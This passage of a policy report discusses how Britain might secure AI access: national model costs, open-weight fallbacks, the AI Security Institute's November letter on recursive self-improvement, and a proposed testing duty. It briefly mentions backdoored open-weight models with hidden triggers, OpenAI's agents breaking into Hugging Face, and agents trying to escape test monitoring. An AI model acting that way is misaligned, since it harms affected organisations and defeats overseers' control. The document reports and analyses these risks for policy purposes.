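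The price of a smaller model depends mainly on its size. Two London companies, Locai Labs and Civo, plan general-purpose models of up to 30 billion parameters and larger ones of around 256 billion, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*. If a larger model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take 5.5 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier for Isambard-AI, or six weeks on the entire machine. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) values 160,000 GPU-hours at just over £500,000. At that rate, the run would use about £17 million of computing time. Data, staff, experiments and failed runs would add to the cost.

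Adapting an open-weight model is cheaper than building one from scratch because its developer has already paid for the most expensive training. British engineers could train it further on clinical guidance or case law, for example.

### How far behind would a British model be?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. The cost of a final frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 2.4-fold a year if the count starts in 2016. Meanwhile, better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold saving each year. A country can therefore always build an older model cheaply. These figures give a rough estimate of how old:

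L = ln(F/B) / ln(2.8g)

How far a country's model lags behind the frontier depends on the cost of a frontier run, how fast that cost grows each year, and what the country spends on its own run. If a frontier run costs $1 billion, a country that spends $10 million would be two to two and a half years behind, and one that spends $100 million would be about a year behind. If the country's budget then stayed the same while frontier costs kept rising, it would fall roughly another six months behind every year.

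The formula leaves out falling chip prices, which would shorten the lag. It also assumes that the national team knows the best training methods, which is optimistic because companies keep many of them secret. Woodward and Rogoyski add that money alone does not buy the experience of the leading laboratories.

In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones. If the lag is similar for other work, the best open-weight model would give British engineers a better starting point than any model they could train from scratch for $100 million. Training a British model from scratch is therefore poor value as insurance against losing access to American models.

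The journalist Tom Ough is more hopeful. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes his view that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. Building on open-weight models would save a lot of money. But catching up with the closed models would take further training on a scale close to theirs, and Britain would still depend on someone else to publish the next open-weight model.

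A slowdown at the frontier would help more, because a fixed budget would then go further. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome a slowdown but think it unwise to plan on one, since recent forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly been premature.

### Lumen Sovereign

The most prominent British attempt is Lumen Sovereign, from the London start-up Cosine. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Cosine plans to train the model from scratch on Isambard-AI, using datasets it built itself, instead of adapting an open-weight model. Customers would run it on their own machines, without sending data outside their organisation. Intended uses include cyber security, money-laundering checks, legal review and hospital administration.

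Babcock, BAE Systems, BT, Lloyds, NatWest and the London Stock Exchange Group are among the companies that signed memoranda to help define the model's uses, security requirements and governance, a much smaller commitment than agreeing to buy it. Vodafone's business arm joined in July, and Hazell says the Turing is involved too. Thoughtworks' *Sovereign AI addresses the wrong dependency* puts the project's government funding at £500 million, but that is the size of the whole Sovereign AI Fund, which has awarded Cosine computing time.

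It is hard to call Lumen Sovereign a "frontier" model in the usual sense, as Cosine does. Even if the company received the fund's maximum of one million GPU-hours, it would have about 1/350 of the compute used in the largest training runs of 2025. The model might still do well at the specific jobs its designers chose.

Cosine aimed to have the model ready by the end of 2026. On 22 July, Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* still described the training as something expected to happen. In late October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which promotes Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech, said the model was "being developed". There seem to be no public test results, so nobody outside the project can yet judge how good it is.

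Lumen Sovereign is also not the publicly governed model the council had in mind. Cosine is a private company that can set the price, choose its customers and sell itself to a foreign buyer. A bank with a copy on its own machines would be well protected against an American export order if its contract let it keep the copy. But a researcher who wanted to examine how the model was trained would need Cosine's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski say that what appears to be the same project is an open-weight model, but in its announcement, as Tech.eu reports it, Cosine promises only that customers can run the model themselves.

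### National models abroad

Switzerland already has a model much closer to the council's idea. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights and training code, and documented the data in enough detail for others to reconstruct it. In its developers' own tests, Apertus came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tasks. That is respectable for a public project, though the leading closed models would be a much harder comparison. The developers trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens. Repeating that run would cost about £14 million in processor time at DSIT's rate, so Britain could afford an equivalent.

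India has supported Sarvam, a family of models trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski see this as a way to achieve sovereignty by providing useful services, without trying to match the most advanced models. The case for a similar British model is weaker, because American developers already serve English speakers well. Welsh and Gaelic are exceptions, but adapting an existing model would probably be enough for them.

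The United Arab Emirates shows that heavy spending does not guarantee independence. It produced the open-weight Falcon models and has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It still relies on American chips, and to get them it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

A national model also needs work after its release. Singh and Sengupta warn that updates, retraining on users' feedback and links to outside services can gradually make a sovereign model dependent on foreign suppliers again. If ministers funded one training run but no team to maintain the model, public services would probably return to better foreign models within a year or two.

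### Open weights as a fallback

Keeping open-weight models ready is the cheapest real protection against a cut-off, but it has several weaknesses. One is that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in publishing large models, a practice the American company Meta pioneered. A British hospital's emergency model might therefore come from a country that British ministers regard as a security threat.

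China could stop its companies from publishing their next models, and the US might restrict the use of those already published. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. A trade group wrote to officials to protest on behalf of 179 founders and companies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite case in Washington that week.

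Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a country should keep its own copy of a model's weights and enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a website or cloud service that hosts them. But the stored model would become outdated, and Britain would have to replace it while newer ones were still available.

Hidden flaws are harder to deal with. A downloaded model could contain a backdoor like those in the poisoning study, and testers who did not know the trigger phrase could not be sure that further training in Britain had removed it. Williamson also worries about the values of foreign models, and says some Chinese systems avoid discussing sensitive episodes in history.

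British engineers can limit the damage without finding every flaw. If they run the model on a network with no internet connection, it cannot send patients' records abroad. They can also restrict which files it may open and require a person to approve its actions. These precautions make sense for accidental errors too, since Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous. The precautions would not stop a model from giving a doctor subtly wrong advice, so some jobs should go back to people in an emergency.

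The machines are affordable. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 closely connected processors, and 64 cost about £1.8 million for a year of continuous use at DSIT's rate. Isambard-AI has enough processors for 84 such groups, though its connections might not suit the model. A national service would need many groups to answer everyone at once. Staffing is the larger difficulty, because few hospitals or councils could hire people to install the model, test it on each service, fix it at night and keep practising the switch. A shared national team would be a better use of the few available specialists.

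### Would the layers have held?

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend several layers of protection because they consider none reliable alone. The two interruptions of 2026 are a fair test of those layers.

| Layer | Effect on the June export order | Effect on the autumn delay for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees of access from Washington | Might have kept Mythos 5 for vetted British users; less likely to have kept Fable 5 | The most direct remedy, if Washington honoured it |
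| Control over inference | Kept services running on open weights; no use for the withdrawn models | No help with unreleased closed models |
| Open-weight fallback | Available, but most users could return to older American models | Other models to test, but no early warning |
| Pooled regional capability | None ready to use | None ready to use |
| Talent | Faster switching and testing | Probably helped Britain to regain access |
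| Basic cyber resilience | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The guarantees would resemble agreements on energy or defence supplies. Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, exempt them where possible and offer some remedy if it cut off their access. These guarantees would have been most useful to Mythos 5 users and the institute's testers, who are few and easy to identify. But they might not last, since Washington suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal within three months over an unrelated trade dispute.

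A second supplier was more useful in June than any of these layers. Thoughtworks describes a team that relied almost entirely on Fable 5 for coding and switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, within hours. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and an open-weight model in a domestic data centre. They also want organisations with critical services to test switching between models regularly. In June 2026 the White House also told US security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

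Neither interruption tested the open-weight fallback properly, because other American models were always on sale.

AI talent takes years to build, but Britain may be able to recruit some from abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Some who would once have gone there might come to Britain if visas and salaries were good enough.

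Britain's next pound is best spent on basic cyber resilience. Most attacks exploit basic failings, so Woodward and Rogoyski think fixing these almost certainly buys a country with limited money more protection today than training a model would.

### Would a public model make AI safer?

The best safety argument for a public model is that researchers could study how it was made. Unlike with a closed model, the AI Security Institute could trace a dangerous ability to particular data, remove that data, retrain the model and see whether the ability disappeared.

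Control would also help with everyday systems. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that governments cannot assess bias or accuracy properly without a model's weights, training data and decision logic. Its argument concerns the hundreds of systems in hospitals, welfare offices and councils that inspectors can examine only with the vendor's consent. A public model would solve this problem for the services that used it. For other services, ministers could write inspection rights into contracts, which would cost less than training a model.

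A public developer could also set an example by publishing its safety tests, its accidents and its reasons for releasing or delaying a model. If that proved practical, ministers would find it easier to demand the same from companies that didn't follow the example. ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) proposes linking open-source development with public computing resources and use by public institutions, which would let the developer learn from real users.

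Much of the research benefit does not require a national product, such as a new assistant for the public. The poisoning study used 72 small models, and Apertus is already open for anyone to examine. British researchers could do similar work if they had a regular share of the public supercomputers for training experimental models.

The main arguments against a public model concern competition and staff. AI companies already hurry to release models before their rivals do, and a government-backed competitor could add to the pressure. This is a serious objection to Britain building a frontier model, because ministers who had spent billions would want it launched on time. The objection is weak for a model two years behind the frontier, since no American company would cut its safety tests to stay ahead of it.

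Even a modest project would face a shortage of specialists. The people who can train a large model are often the same people who can test one, and the institute has only a little over 100 technical staff. If a national laboratory hired 20 of them, the institute would lose nearly a fifth of the expertise that gives Britain influence abroad, to build a model that few foreign governments would need.

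Public ownership would also mean that the institute had to test its own government's model, and ministers might dislike a finding that delayed their project. An outside body should therefore decide whether the model is safe to release. KultureGeek adds that a national model must not become a tool for government communication, so its rules on political and historical questions would have to be public. Publishing the weights would add little danger while better open-weight models were available, but the risk would grow with the model's ability.

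### Sharing the cost with allies

Several countries together could afford a much better model than Britain could alone. If ten of them split a $1 billion training run equally, each would pay $100 million. But if training costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, each country's share would reach nearly $1.4 billion after three years, not including spending on data centres.

The European Union has the most developed plan for shared computing. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that one American site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. The European centres will also use imported chips, and industrial electricity in Europe costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. A pooled project could still produce a strong model, but it would remain subject to American controls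 on chip exports.

Britain faces an additional difficulty because it is outside the EU and European-led consortia will run the gigafactories. It lost access to Galileo's secure service after Brexit, which is a reason to settle its rights before contributing. A partnership with countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia would avoid the EU's membership rules, but its members would have to agree on where to put the computers, whose companies could use the model and who would decide whether it was safe.

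Britain could protect itself better in a shared AI project than it did in the Galileo satellite programme. Satellites need a central operator, but every member of an AI project could hold a complete copy of the weights and run it at home. A country that left or fell out with its partners would then keep a working model, though it would lose access to later versions. Each extra copy would also increase the risk of theft. Britain should make holding its own copy a condition of joining, and keep enough compute and staff to use it.

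## From test results to government decisions and law

A government that employs its own testers still has to decide what to do about their findings. In April 2026 that was easy, because ministers responded with advice, which takes little effort and needs nobody's agreement. Within days of the institute's findings on Mythos Preview, two ministers wrote to warn businesses in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), and the head of the NCSC used the Financial Times to call for better basic security, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). In November the institute gave Andy Burnham a warning that would be much harder to act on.

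### The letter of 29 November

In a letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. If the trend went far enough, AI systems could build better AI systems without human involvement, and those could build better ones still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the letter. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that they were "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, and they thought clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. That is a reason to act early, but it also makes the warning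 hard to test, because a lack of clear early signs would not count against it.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarises the evidence, which came from three years of the institute's own research and from data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers shared. In August 2026 Claude, under human supervision, did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed almost six eight-hour days of agent work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At customer prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice what the researchers were paid, excluding shares.

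These figures show that companies use agents far more than before, but they don't measure how much faster the companies' models improve as a result. Agents can spend many hours on experiments that produce nothing useful. The companies also produced many of the figures themselves.

In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the American research organisation RAND had reached a similar view in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. They found that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its successors. They could not tell how much AI was accelerating this research because the leading companies do not report it systematically.

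De Zoete and Burnikell were also worried about partial automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems check the work, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Governments may also learn about new abilities late, because companies use their best models internally for months before selling them and may never sell some. The directors acknowledged that shortages of compute and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

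Their remedy was a set of voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research and managing risks, which the institute would soon publish in draft. Although the standards would be voluntary, they were a change of role for the institute. A year earlier, the UK government had said that the institute's first trends report was not intended to make policy recommendations.

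### What Burnham decided, and why

On 30 November Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He told them that AI tools had enabled a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions. He based this claim on the "speed and nature" of the attack, and investigators had not yet established who was responsible. The department had taken services offline as a precaution, but payments continued and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

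10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the government's response to both the letter and the attack.

| Measure | Status after 30 November | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Decided | Probably both the letter and the attack |
| Investigation of the attack and a review of every department's cyber defences | Ordered | The attack |
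| Review of whether new cyber rules should cover government services | Promised, through an amendment to a bill | Probably the attack |
| International technical standards | Due from the institute before the G20 meeting in Miami | Work the institute announced on 12 October |
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda in 2027 | Promised | Burnham's UN speech of 22 September |
| A "Manchester Compact" on AI safety | An aim for November 2027 | The UN speech, with more emphasis on human control after the letter |

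Much of the international plan is older than the letter. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that Burnham had promised in September to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to seek common principles on transparency and access. He wanted to copy the small working groups that the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis, which agreed principles for each country to apply at home.

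The letter probably explains why Burnham talked so much about self-improving AI in November. But he had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and may have heard similar concerns from them. The institute may have written the letter for his appearance before the committee.

The attack had a clearer effect on domestic policy, although Burnham was under other pressure too. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) mentions a series of technology outages, a Bank of England warning about frontier models, and the NCSC's advice to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may be because organisations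 were looking harder for signs of AI. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted by The Week, thinks it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

Daily contact with experts inside government may have influenced Burnham more than one letter did. Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham that summer. Burnham admitted to the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the cabinet. He said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had, and that Kanishka Narayan had greatly improved everyone's understanding of AI.

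The new cabinet committee can take decisions that bind every department, whereas the AI Taskforce develops strategy. The committee could therefore settle disputes between the Cabinet Office and the business department, which share responsibility for AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose the risks they know of and report incidents promptly. Outside experts should be able to verify that companies keep those risks under control. Finally, AI should benefit the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

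Governments could turn the second and third principles into law now, by specifying what companies must report and whom they must allow to check their work. The first principle depends partly on unfinished research, because the institute doubts that current techniques will control much more capable systems. The fourth is too broad to verify. Britain would also be asking other countries to support disclosure and independent checks that its own law does not require.

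The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham accepted the world had to move faster than that. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, models will be able to complete tasks nearly six times as long by the summit.

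The AI Security Institute's technical standards could have an effect sooner, but companies would be free to ignore them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped good practice would later inform formal standards.

American support is also doubtful. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) points out that Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and that the G20 works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members. In February 2025 Britain refused to sign a declaration that 57 countries had signed in Paris, complaining that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, according to The Independent's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'*. A compact that only restated Burnham's principles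 would deserve the same complaint. To be useful, a compact would have to specify details such as which incidents a developer must report, to whom and how soon.

### The bill that has not arrived

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July repeated the intention but did not include a bill. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, later pledged to make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory. ControlAI, a campaign group, cited that pledge in 2025 when it proposed an independent AI regulator built on the institute. By then ministers had postponed the bill, reportedly first to see what the Trump administration would do and then to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright.

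In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that existing regulators would regulate AI, informed by the institute's findings, according to Westminster Brief. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, a parliamentary committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and reporting requirements adequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September and called for a comprehensive AI bill, but Burnham's announcement on 30 November did not include one.

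Ministers are instead relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. It would strengthen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The new rules would not cover government services such as the DWP's, and the amendment Burnham promised commits ministers only to reviewing whether to include them.

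The bill aims to protect services from attack, whatever tools the attacker uses, and does not require anyone to test an AI model. If criminals used a model to attack a water company, the company would have to report the attack. If the model's developer had found the same hacking ability in its own tests a month earlier, it would not have to tell the institute.

### What a testing duty could require

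Parliament could make testing a condition of selling an advanced model in Britain. An act could require developers to notify the institute about any model above a certain level of capability and to give it access to the model for, say, four weeks before launch. Developers could also be required to provide a version with the safeguards switched off and to report serious incidents. The act could let a regulator fine companies that broke these rules.

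Under this duty, a company would have to submit its model for testing but could still release it after an unfavourable result. Memex's *The six principles of AI* (2026), an imagined King's Speech for Burnham, goes further and proposes prohibiting the release of models that pose an "unreasonable risk". Ministers would then have to define "unreasonable risk" and probably defend the definition in court. The duty to submit models would still guarantee the institute enough time to attack their safeguards properly.

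The main gap in a rule about sales is that it does not cover models not for sale in Britain. In September 2026 such a rule would have covered Claude Fable 5.1 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It would also exclude models that companies keep for their own research, which were a large part of the institute's concern in November.

A broader act could require any company selling an advanced model in Britain to disclose how much of its research is done by AI and what its best internal models can do. That would provide some of the information Sarma and colleagues could not find. Companies would resist because it would reveal their plans to a foreign government. Stuart Harvey, a software executive quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, wants Britain to make transparency about training data a condition of operating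 there, and argues that the country "shouldn't need their permission".

### What if Washington forbids it?

A British act could not protect an American company from punishment in the United States. Under the export order of June 2026, Anthropic would have broken American law by giving British testers its new models without a licence, even if a British statute required it to. It could have obeyed both governments only by keeping the models off the British market, which the order had already forced it to do.

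In the autumn dispute, by contrast, the White House reportedly made a request, with no known legal order behind it. A company can more easily refuse a request if complying would break the law in a country where it wants to do business. A testing duty would therefore offer some protection against informal pressure but hardly any against a formal order. The White House could also respond by turning its request into an order.

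Companies might threaten to leave Britain rather than comply. If one developer left, it could lose customers to rivals that had accepted the law. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all left, they would lose a modest part of their worldwide revenue, but British companies and public services would lose most of the best models at once. In that case, ministers would probably give way first. They would also find it harder to confront Anthropic once jobseekers relied on its model through GOV.UK.

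The European Union's experience suggests that delayed launches are more likely than a general withdrawal. In 2024 Apple, citing competition rules, held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU, where they launched about five months after their American debut. Meta withheld one of its Llama models from the EU that year because of uncertainty about regulation. These cases show that large companies will keep a product from a market bigger than Britain's, although neither dispute was about safety tests.

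The EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and the leading American developers still sell there. But the EU's cyber security agency began testing Mythos 5 months after British testers did. A law therefore seems unlikely to drive the companies away, but it does not guarantee early access. Britain could reduce the risk of delays by applying its law to the same models as the EU and accepting the same documents, so that companies would not have to do the work twice.

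### Would companies become less open?

Opponents of a legal duty to disclose argue that it would give the institute less useful information. Under the voluntary system, companies have shared unreleased versions of models and details of their internal security. OpenAI and Anthropic also provided data for the November letter. An act written two years earlier would probably not have required OpenAI to count its agents' working hours. If the law required disclosure, company lawyers would examine every document, and researchers who now discuss problems freely might say only what they had to.

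This is a serious risk, but aviation shows that compulsory and voluntary reporting can work together. British airlines must report serious incidents to their regulator, while pilots can also report mistakes in confidence to an independent charity. Similarly, a regulator could enforce a minimum duty on AI developers, and the institute could discuss everything else with them informally.

Some developers may accept a legal duty. In an essay that November, Amodei proposed that legislation should include risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators. On the day of Burnham's evidence, Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. British law did not require the delay. Anthropic had also left the institute out of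 testing Mythos 5.1 in September, so its chief executive's support for testing does not guarantee access to a particular model.

On balance, a narrow duty is worth having. It would set a minimum period for tests and give companies a reason to refuse informal requests from Washington. However, the institute would still need the companies' goodwill for anything they did not sell in Britain.

### A voice without power?

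Sceptics think expertise lets British ministers describe the danger in detail but gives them little power to act on it. Burnham's conversations with the companies fit that view, since he "pressed" Amodei and Hassabis about the pace of progress and asked developers to be transparent, but could not order them to do anything. Britain has neither the American government's direct authority over the companies nor the EU's market. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the incoming prime minister to build national strengths and alliances that would give a middle power leverage.

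History only partly supports the usual reply that Britain can bring other governments together because it has independent evidence. In November 2023 Britain persuaded 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, to sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute had barely started work, so evidence from its tests cannot explain that success.

Evidence becomes more useful once governments have to agree on details. Suppose a developer tells the G20 that its monitoring can catch an agent trying to escape from a test. Most governments have no way to check this, but the AI Security Institute could try to defeat the monitoring and show them the results. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute had already announced closer work with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June.

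The American think tank IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on ways to verify that companies follow them. It points to a July appeal in which over 1,300 people working at the leading AI developers urged Washington to become able to "pace" such research by coordinating with other countries. Britain can help write those guidelines without controlling a frontier model. If larger markets then made them a condition of sale, American developers would have to follow rules that Britain could not enforce alone.
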